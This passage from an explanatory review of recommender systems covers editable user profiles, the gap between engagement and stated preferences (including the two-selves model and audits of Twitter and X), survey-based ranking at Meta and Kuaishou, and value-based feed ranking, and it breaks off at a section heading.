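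The news recommender YourNews built a profile from the 100 most heavily weighted words in the articles a person had opened. It displayed the words beside the news, with the more important ones in larger type. People could remove a word with a click or type in a new one, and the recommendations changed at once.

Ten graduate students acted as analysts preparing reports on school security and food contamination. Each student used the editable profile for one topic and a version with a hidden profile for the other. They spent 15 minutes on each topic in each of two sessions. The second session added nine days of news, so they had to find new developments. Annotators judged which articles were relevant.

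| Measure | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items in the reports that were relevant | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Share of main events covered, food contamination | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Share of main events covered, school security | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Articles closed within ten seconds, second session | 49% | 55% |

The editable profile did worse on every measure, and its recommendations were less accurate. Students who made more edits tended to get worse recommendations. But only five students had the editable version for each topic. For school security, two of the five made no edits, and one student who removed 15 words had a large influence on the result. Only 30% of this student's top twenty recommendations were relevant, compared with 84% to 100% for the other four. Each edit is associated with a loss of about four percentage points across all five students, but only about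 two if this student is excluded.

The relationship was weak for food contamination. About 61% of recommendations were relevant both for a student who removed five words and for one who removed none. Ahn and colleagues suggest that removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one, but they got this figure by trying different weights and choosing the one that best fitted the ten students. Poor recommendations may also have led people to edit more. The student who removed 15 words already had the worst recommendations at the start of the second session, although edits made in the first session could have caused that.

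Ahn and colleagues think the most likely reason that immediate feedback didn't help is that the students couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. The students' opinions fit this explanation. They gave the editable version an average of 3.9 out of 5 for their overall experience and the hidden version 3.4, although the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper describes 1 as the most favourable answer but interprets high scores as favourable, so the description is presumably a slip.)

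A second possible cause is that students used the profile to get rid of stories they already knew. YourNews ranked articles mainly by how well they matched the profile and did little to favour new information, so the top of the list filled with repeats. A student who had read enough about contaminated spinach might have removed "spinach" from the profile, which would also have lowered the ranking of new reports about it. Rocchio's formula had the same weakness. The students' reports covered fewer events, so the edits do not seem to have brought the variety they wanted. Ahn and colleagues thought that editing might still help in a system that was better at finding new information.

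The experiment is better evidence about keyword profiles than about user control in general. The students had no particular interest in the topics, and they could not use a keyword to ask for something they had not read. MovieLens users who wanted more recent films did have a control for that.

### Why embeddings replaced readable models

Readable models took a lot of work to build or to check. By the end of its trial, Grundy had 90 stereotypes, 115 triggers and a vocabulary of 153 words, and every novel also had to be described by suitable traits. YourNews collected its words automatically, but it kept separate profiles of recent and long-term interests for each of eight topics. At 100 words per profile, one person could have 1,600 entries. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, note that large sets of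 broad and narrow keywords can lead to complicated interfaces where changing the results takes a lot of effort.

Embeddings avoid most of this work because a system can learn them from ratings or clicks without anyone describing the items. They can also capture patterns in taste that have no name. Training can adjust an embedding in whatever way improves the predictions, whereas a readable profile also has to make sense to a person. For a company that judged its recommender by predicted clicks, making the model readable took extra work and brought no measured benefit. Kay had observed in 2001 that commercial developers seemed to put their effort into attractive displays, because deeper forms of control didn't appear to justify the expense.

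Radlinski and colleagues pointed out that recommender systems rarely show people the embeddings that represent them, and that someone whose interests change may have to wait for the system to adjust. They instead proposed short profiles in ordinary sentences, which language models had recently made plausible.

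## The gap between what people click and what they say they want

A recommender that learns from clicks and viewing time relies on the assumption that people choose what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a system to the host of a party who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest might be delighted by a refill, or might be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, even while still eating from it. The host can't tell which from the number of crisps eaten. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be a safer choice.

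Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. It can still make them worse off, because it measures how well they are doing by how much they watch. The model leaves out a common explanation for regretted hours on social media, which is that platforms earn money from attention whether or not anyone enjoys the visit.

### A model with two selves

The model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and considers whether the visit is worth the time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences, which is the most disputed step in their argument.

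Suppose Ruth opens a video app. Four numbers describe her visit:

- v is the average value of a video to her reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time a video takes.
- q is the probability, after each video, that her reflective self still wants another.
- p is the probability that a video hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

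While Ruth's interest lasts, she gains v − W from each video on average, and she watches an average of 1/(1 − q) videos in this phase. After that, the videos are worth nothing to her and each one costs her W, but she can leave only when one fails to hook her. On average she watches p/(1 − p) of these unwanted videos. Adding the two phases gives the expected number of videos, E[T], and her expected net benefit, E[S]:

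E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Ruth knows roughly what a visit will be like, so if her expected benefit is negative she doesn't open the app at all.

If W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, Ruth wants five videos on an average visit, and each is worth half a unit more to her than the alternative. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

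| Moreishness, p | Videos watched | Unwanted videos | Net benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

The platform can observe only the number of videos watched, so when Ruth's visits grow from five videos to seven, it concludes that she is enjoying herself more, although her benefit has fallen by four fifths. The longest visit she will accept is 7.5 videos, at a moreishness of about 0.71, where her net benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero net benefit. Any further increase in moreishness makes her quit, and the platform gets no warning because her visits had been getting longer until then.

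Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform found videos that held Ruth's real interest for longer, raising q to about 0.83, she would watch six per visit and her benefit would rise to 3. She also watches six per visit when p is 0.5 in the table, but her benefit is then only 1.5.

Moreishness is not always bad, because videos that hook people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose a video's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Ruth's benefit now climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 when p is 0.5, so a platform that follows engagement up to that point helps her. But engagement keeps rising after her benefit starts to fall, and peaks at about eleven videos per visit, when her benefit has fallen to zero.

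Even when nothing is moreish, engagement can also mislead if a platform stretches out something useful. Ten videos worth 1.2 each would give Ruth a net benefit of 2, less than she gets from five worth 1.5 each. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. They also show that engagement is a fairly safe guide when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. A feed that mixes clock repair, celebrity gossip and election news is unlikely to meet both conditions.

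To find out whether people are staying longer than they want to, a platform could ask them how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they did. It could also check whether fewer people are visiting while those who do visit stay longer. A reminder to take a break would give people who were merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. The model proves that a platform with good intentions and perfect engagement data can still misjudge what its users want. It is too simple to estimate how common the problem is, since it ignores habits and assumes that the feed doesn't adapt during a visit.

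### Working back from behaviour to what people want

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) extends the argument to any system trained on human behaviour. It compares behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, and converting these times into distances requires physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring what people want from their clicks similarly requires psychology. More click data would improve predictions of what people will click next, but would not show whether they were glad of their earlier clicks.

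They therefore want algorithms to infer the mental state behind the behaviour. For a recommender, this mental state is a preference, by which they mean what someone would choose after more deliberation. They accept that nobody can measure true preferences, but think a partial correction is still worth having. Search engines, for example, already correct for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top.

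Their main evidence is an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, and in India it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. These gaps remained after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked, users valued the two groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions didn't show the same pattern, and people presumably think harder about adding a friend than about pausing on a post. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The feed seems to have learned from quick reactions its users would not have endorsed.

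Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest two ways to infer users' preferences from their behaviour. A platform can compare behaviours that need different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end, and treat the click as less reliable when the two disagree. It can also survey a small sample of users to learn how behaviour relates to preference. Putting more weight on deliberate actions would reduce the bias but not remove it, and reducing it further requires a mathematical theory of how impulsive behaviour departs from preference. They admit that such theories are mostly lacking, so for now the proposal that systems should infer mental states is largely a research programme.

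### What Twitter's ranking added

Users may want the angry posts in their feeds, since they chose whom to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, designed an audit of Twitter to separate people's choices from the effects of the algorithm. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based feed would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions in each one and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

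The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweets' authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
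| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, even though the audit found that they wanted its political tweets less. The gap was clearest in politics. Overall, people slightly preferred the feed's tweets and felt a little happier reading them, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking gives people a worse feed in general.

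Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from people's answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

Almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The drawback of a feed that follows users' answers is therefore that it could show people more of what they already believe. Readers' opinions of the two sides after reading the tweets did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement-based one. The removal of opponents' tweets also contrasts with the Facebook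 audit, where people's answers favoured more contact with friends of another race or religion than the algorithm gave them. A preference for one's own political side seems to be at least partly deliberate.

When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. This tie-break adds the designer's judgement to the users' answers. Because users are asked about one tweet at a time, someone who values tolerance may still say no to every tweet from the other side.

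The researchers planned the rest of the study in advance, but the third feed was an exploratory addition. It was drawn from only about twenty tweets, around half of them selected by engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents for people to say yes to. The feed also used each reader's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Each person took part at one point in time, so the lower opinion of opponents may not have lasted. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months found no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

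*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) directly compared X's feed with the stated values of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Each person ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model identified the values in posts. The posts of followed accounts broadly matched the person's values, with an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with the person's values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and it disappeared for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

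Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the party. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Twitter's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. This complicates the proposal to trust actions that are more deliberate, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan include commenting among them. Writing an angry reply takes more effort than liking a post, but that effort doesn't show that the person wants more posts of that kind. The evidence is thin, because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people and have not tested the explanation by experiment.

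### Twenty young adults build a news feed

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) looked at how people explain the gap and what they would do about it. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. In a survey, each person had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed.

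Kim and colleagues judged quality mainly by the source. They classed sources as low quality if they were conspiracy pages, highly partisan pages or untrustworthy news outlets, meaning those that scored below 60 out of 100 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. People gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but engaged with both kinds about equally.

A person had a gap if they engaged with low-quality news in the first feed and then gave that type of post at most one coin. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap, so the study cannot show how common the gap is, and the exclusion explains part of the contrast between coins and clicks. A rating of the source is also a rough measure of news quality, because an unreliable outlet can publish an accurate story.

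In an interview, each of the twenty people in the final sample then chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from fifteen posts. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by how much engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants preferred their own version. They talked mainly about balance and accuracy but also allowed entertaining posts, though one participant ruled out people "throwing insults back and forth".

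These feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as well as the engagement-based one, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that stated preferences need not produce echo chambers. But their participants were choosing for an imaginary 18-year-old, and it is easier to choose balanced news for someone else than to read it every day. Milli and colleagues' participants answered for themselves.

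Four of the twenty built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose because they thought a company would want to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. A system that followed these two people's choices exactly would not have given them the feed they said they wanted.

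### How far to trust what people say

Economists have long had reasons to prefer behaviour to words as evidence of what people want. One reason is that buying or watching something uses money or time that could have been spent elsewhere, while stating a preference does not. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford contrasts the sophisticated musical taste he claims with the record of what he plays. People also say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or wish for independent bookshops in their town and then buy their books online.

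People sometimes state preferences that make them look good. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study knew that researchers would read their answers, and saying they don't want an angry political tweet is the respectable choice. The same pressure may have affected the Facebook audit, since few people would want to appear less interested in friends of another race. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users partly to avoid this problem, but their participants were then answering about what someone else should read.

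People may also not know their own tastes, which is why Rich decided against letting Grundy's users write their own profiles. Someone who has never heard a kind of music cannot ask for it. *The Inversion Problem* describes an imaginary "smart" pantry that learns from what its owner eats. It buys far too many Doritos, but it also finds foods that the owner didn't know existed and turns out to like.

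Other statements are sincere but don't last. Ruth might ask for long economics documentaries on Sunday evening, then want to watch someone restore a clock after work on Wednesday. Neither preference is permanent. If she skips the documentaries for a month, that is some evidence that she was describing the person she would like to be.

The best argument for using stated preferences is that they can contain information that clicks lack. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who enjoys it and is glad to has what Ashton and Franklin call a righteous one. Both people watch to the end, so viewing time can't distinguish them, but a well-chosen question might. Behaviour is sometimes reflective too. Deleting an app or setting a time limit is probably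 better evidence of what a person wants than a survey answer tapped in half a second. The circumstances in which people act or answer can matter more than whether the evidence is an action or a statement.

This approach can also be criticised as paternalistic. If a platform shows Ruth fewer of the videos she keeps watching because it has concluded that she doesn't really want them, it is overriding her choices on the basis of a theory about her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with better reasoning. They argue that this assumes an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The reflective self in the two-selves model is much like this agent, since it knows what it wants and plans ahead but can't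 always stop watching. If people have no such inner agent, there may be no consistent set of preferences for a platform to recover.

A platform that ranks by clicks still has to decide which of people's choices to respect, because people choose differently in different contexts, even when the change of context seems irrelevant to the choice (Thoma 2020). It makes this decision whenever it sets how much a reply counts relative to a like. Joe Edelman, of the School for Social Design, replies to the charge of paternalism that we can trust people to know best without treating their choices as conclusive evidence of their values. We need another source of information about those values that comes from the people themselves.

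This reply is convincing if the platform asks people what they want and acts on the answer. It does not justify deciding what is good for them, which is a separate question. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) about an article by Stray and two colleagues, makes this distinction, explaining that watching people's choices reveals neither what they want nor what is best for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further and dispute the usual justification of recommenders, that they do good by satisfying preferences. If preference satisfaction is the wrong standard, measuring preferences better will not be enough to justify recommenders.

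Predicting what people want from what similar people say can also bring back paternalism. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a survey in which 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes have fewer doubts, and they propose applying the pattern to similar people. A 50-year-old who eats Doritos without regret would then get fewer because of other people's answers. She could correct this by telling the pantry, but only if she could find out about the rule and her answer overrode it.

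## Putting survey answers and quality scores into the ranking

Large platforms already survey some users about individual posts, train models on the answers to predict how other users would respond, and add those predictions to the ranking score. Ruth may never see such a survey, but the platform's prediction of her answer can still move the clock post up or down her feed.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the practice in their workshop report, published in a journal in 2025. The 18 participants came from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys, but companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement may be unusually keen on those alternatives. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive".

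### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

The platform chooses whom to survey, so the answers don't come mostly from the small share of users who produce most of the likes and comments. Surveys can also record dislike. According to *USM* (2024), recommenders tend to give more weight to positive signals because negative ones are scarce. The paper proposes using in-feed surveys to predict and limit bad experiences.

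But very few people answer. The Chinese video app Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of these (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). A million views produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers. The people who respond may also differ from those who don't. The Meta study *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. This corrects for differences in age, region and activity, but not for differences in taste between people who are alike in those respects.

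The timing of a survey also affects who gets asked. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it never surveys people who swipe away at once. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

A model can learn from so few answers if it starts from what the platform already predicts. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta reduced the answers to yes or no and trained a small model on them. The model's inputs are the main ranking model's predictions, so it mainly has to learn which combinations of predicted behaviour go with a "yes". It was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for Meta's earlier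 rule of thumb. Of the videos it classed as matches, 63.2% were matches according to the viewer, up from 48.3%.

This kind of model will be poor at detecting guilty pleasures because it relies heavily on predicted behaviour. Meta added information about the content and users' habits, which might help.

One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, although some models do better. Well-calibrated predictions with a correlation of 0.2 vary only a fifth as much as the answers. If half of all answers are "yes", most predictions will fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Posts A and B in the first ranking-score example had predicted "worth my time" values of 0.20 and 0.60. If this narrower range changed those values to 0.40 and 0.60, the weight of 0.5 that put B ahead would leave both posts tied at 0.50. A platform can raise the weight to compensate,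 but this also increases the effect of the model's mistakes. Several platforms found that the same model's performance varied by subject, for example between cats and politics.

### Adding the prediction to the score

The simplest method is to treat the predicted answer as one more signal with its own weight. Bakhshi and colleagues instead changed a video's score only when the model was fairly sure:

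- If p > 0.76, new score = old score + α
- If p < 0.38, new score = old score − β(0.38 − p)
- Otherwise, the score stays the same

Here p is the predicted probability of a favourable answer, and α and β set the size of the changes. The upper threshold was chosen so that about 80% of the videos above it would get a favourable answer, and the lower one so that about 60% of those below it would get an unfavourable one.

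Kuaishou uses the survey answers during training. When a model learns from clicks and answers together, the clicks outweigh the answers, so Li and colleagues trained a separate small network on the answers, with parameters that the clicks cannot change. Where the answers favour one video over another, training pushes the main model to do the same, most strongly where its preference is weaker than the small network's. The main model's score alone then decides the order, with no survey term in the ranking formula, but the designers still choose how much weight the answers get in training. Above a certain weight, the rankings predicted even the answers less accurately.

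These methods reorder videos that retrieval has already found. Meta also uses its survey model before ranking, to revise the stored profile of a person's interests and retrieve more videos that match it. With predicted survey answers, the system can find videos it would have missed using clicks alone.

### What the company experiments found

In an early test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer a "worth your time" question. Over 15 days, views of misinformation fell by 12%, although the question didn't mention accuracy. The more recent experiments tested whole feeds of short videos.

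| Experiment, published 2026 | Survey answers | Engagement | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook Reels, over 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | +5.2% overall | Improved, no figure given |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, 14 days | Not reported | Like rate +0.17%, skip rate −0.19% | Sessions per user +0.03% |
| Li and colleagues, 7 days, two parts of the app | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% | Seven-day retention measure +0.04% in both |

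Most of the gains are small. In the study by Bakhshi and colleagues, the gain in sessions per user was only slightly larger than its margin of error of ±0.026%. The drop in uses of "not interested" was clearer, at 2.6%.

In all three experiments, engagement rose along with the survey answers or other signs of approval, so the results don't show what a platform would do if one rose and the other fell. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, explains that platforms value engagement because it keeps people coming back. A change that made people happier with each video but brought them back less often would probably not have launched, so it would not have appeared in a paper about a successful launch. At the 2024 workshop, several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but the participants knew of no clear public evidence.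 The 2026 experiments provide some, over one or two weeks.

Better ratings for individual videos also don't show that people are happier with the platform, which companies ask about separately. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Ranking changes typically shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Such experiments can miss effects that come through other people's behaviour, such as publishers changing what they write to suit the new ranking.

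### The wording of the question

Small changes in a question can change the answers. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed significantly between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. When a survey asks whether a video was "worth your time" on a five-point scale, most answers tend to be 4 or 5 because that is an easy standard to meet, so the scores don't separate a pleasant video from an excellent one. YouTube therefore offered four favourable options, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and one unfavourable one.

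Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions, each answered by about 59,000 to 76,000 people in 18 countries. One asked whether the video was worth the viewer's time, and another asked how well it matched their interests. The third, which was new, asked how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers could predict who would come back the next day with 78% accuracy using only behaviour and background data. Adding answers to the new question raised accuracy to 83%, while the other two questions made no significant difference.

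That result is useful to Meta, but it doesn't make the third question the best measure of what people value. Someone who knows she can't resist celebrity gossip could truthfully answer "very likely" and still wish that weren't true. To answer the "worth your time" question, she has to judge the video. If a company keeps whichever question best predicts return visits, it has again made return visits the goal and is using people's answers to forecast them better.

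A company can also choose a survey question to support a decision it has already made. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a controversial demotion. In 2020 Facebook asked people whether posts were "good for the world". Former employees have claimed that the company picked this wording because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation, and an internal document described the question as support for models that would demote posts. Checking a new question against an existing measure is normal in survey design. But if Facebook chose the question because the answers agreed with the demotions, those answers are not independent evidence that users wanted the posts demoted.

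### Quality scores

An item's quality score is the same for every viewer, whereas a predicted survey answer depends on the viewer. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* lists surveys and independent assessments of quality as Pinterest's two main sources of information besides engagement. Paid raters make some of these assessments, and platforms train models to imitate the raters. Google gives its raters written guidelines for search results, YouTube has predicted which videos are sensational or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Users' survey answers become a quality score if the platform averages them for each item, as Facebook did with "good for the world".

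Many workshop participants had found that items with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially in politics and health. A platform that adds a quality score therefore often loses some engagement, at least at first. In an experiment published in 2017, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it removed several quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of some users' feeds. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

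These are old results from two companies, and most of the details are not public. They are still a reason for caution about the 2026 experiments, because a test that ended after a week or two would have favoured the trashy videos.

When researchers gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Quality scores may explain the increase, because the usual feeds ranked by engagement but also included quality terms that a chronological feed lacks.

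### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, estimate value without a survey. They use one action whose meaning seems clear, which they call an anchor, to work out what more common actions mean. They tested the method on Twitter notifications, using the "See less often" button as the anchor and assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

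On that assumption, every press in any group of notifications comes from the unwanted ones. The share that is unwanted is therefore the overall rate of presses divided by the rate among unwanted notifications:

P(V = 0 | b) = P(A = 1 | b) / P(A = 1 | b, V = 0)

V = 0 means the person doesn't value the notification, A = 1 means they press the button, and b stands for their other behavior.

People often click a notification to find out what it is about before they reject it, so they may press the button on a larger share of the unwanted notifications they click than of unwanted notifications overall. Ignoring this difference can make a click count against a notification when it should count in favour. Suppose half of all notifications are unwanted, and people press the button on 1% of all notifications, or 2% of the unwanted ones, and on 1.2% of those they click. If they press it on 4% of the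 unwanted notifications they click, only 30% of clicked notifications are unwanted, and a click should count in favour. Using the 2% rate instead would give an estimate of 60%, and a click would count against.

The Twitter data showed the same problem. When the model left out the link between clicking and pressing the button, a click lowered the probability that the person valued the notification from 0.5 to 0.32. With the link included, a click raised the probability to 0.65, watching a video to 0.77 and replying to 0.93.

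The method also assumes that the anchor carries information about value whatever else the person did, does not cause any of the other recorded actions, and means the same thing whatever led up to it. A "favourite" would be a poor anchor because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

The 4% in the example is also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe which notifications are unwanted. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated such figures from notifications that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that people valued none of these notifications and half of those its algorithm chose. They call this approach rough and say its main danger is that it could count extra clicks as extra value if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks.

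They checked that the actions came out in a sensible order but did not test the results against survey answers, which they recommend doing later. The high value for replies is doubtful because Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people replied to on X hardly matched those people's values. Someone angry at a tweet may reply to argue and never use "See less often".

### Inferring value from return visits

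Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the two-selves model and ask what a platform could learn from when people come back. They call the impulsive self System 1 and the reflective self System 2. An absorbing but worthless visit may draw someone back soon afterwards, while a useful one makes them more likely to return for a long time. The rate at which a person visits at time t is:

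λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over all earlier visits, each at a time t′, and μ is the rate at which the person would visit regardless of earlier visits. α₁ is the number of extra visits that an earlier visit triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the number it triggers through usefulness. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which these two effects fade, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster.

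Suppose one visit is purely moreish and another is purely useful, and each directly triggers 0.4 extra visits on average. With time measured in days, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0.1, the extra visits arrive as follows.

| When the extra visits happen | After the moreish visit | After the useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Rest of the first week | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Later | 0.00 | 0.20 |

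The moreish visit would look about nine times as good if it were judged by next-day returns. This is another reason to doubt that predicting next-day returns makes a survey question better.

The model gives each person two embeddings, one for what hooks them and one for what they find useful. α₁ and α₂ depend on how closely the items in a visit match each embedding. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if people behave as the model assumes and some fairly mild conditions hold, the timing of visits is enough to distinguish the two embeddings. The platform can then rank items using only the embedding for what people find useful.

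The model excludes long-term addiction, in which people return regardless of how their visits went. If such a habit formed slowly and lasted, the platform would mistake it for usefulness. The platform could also underrate a useful video. If Ruth finds one that solves her problem with a clock, she may have no reason to come back for a month. The method also needs accurate embeddings of the items beforehand, and it assumes that one person's visits don't affect another's, which is unlikely where friends send each other posts. Agarwal and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, where ranking by estimated usefulness served the simulated users much better than ranking by engagement.

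## Ranking posts by the values they express

A platform can predict whether Ruth would say in a survey that a post was worth her time, but that prediction doesn't show what she cares about. Some researchers have therefore tried to rank posts by values directly. A language model labels each post with the values it expresses, the user chooses which values to see more or less of, and the software reorders the feed to match.

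### Which values to use

Such a system needs a list of values that people understand and a model can find in a post. Stray and colleagues compiled their catalogue of about thirty values for a wider purpose than ranking posts. They merged four existing lists, including ones from a large BBC user study and a survey of AI ethics policies, and discussed the result at a workshop with about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society groups. Most participants were American, so they added ideas from the feminist ethic of care and from African philosophies that stress the bonds among people.

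A model can't score individual posts on many of the values in this catalogue. Privacy, accountability and user control describe how a platform operates, and a post's effect on mental health depends on the reader as well as the post. The values also conflict. If someone who seems to have an eating disorder asks for dieting videos, respecting their control over the feed could harm their health. Stray and colleagues discuss such conflicts one at a time and don't offer a general account of which values conflict.

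The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and serve as guiding principles in life. According to *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), his original ten values came from a questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers answered in 20 countries. A 2012 version has 19 values, which Schwartz arranged in a circle where neighbouring values have similar motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

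| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure | Conservation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility | Openness to change |

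### Scores and weights

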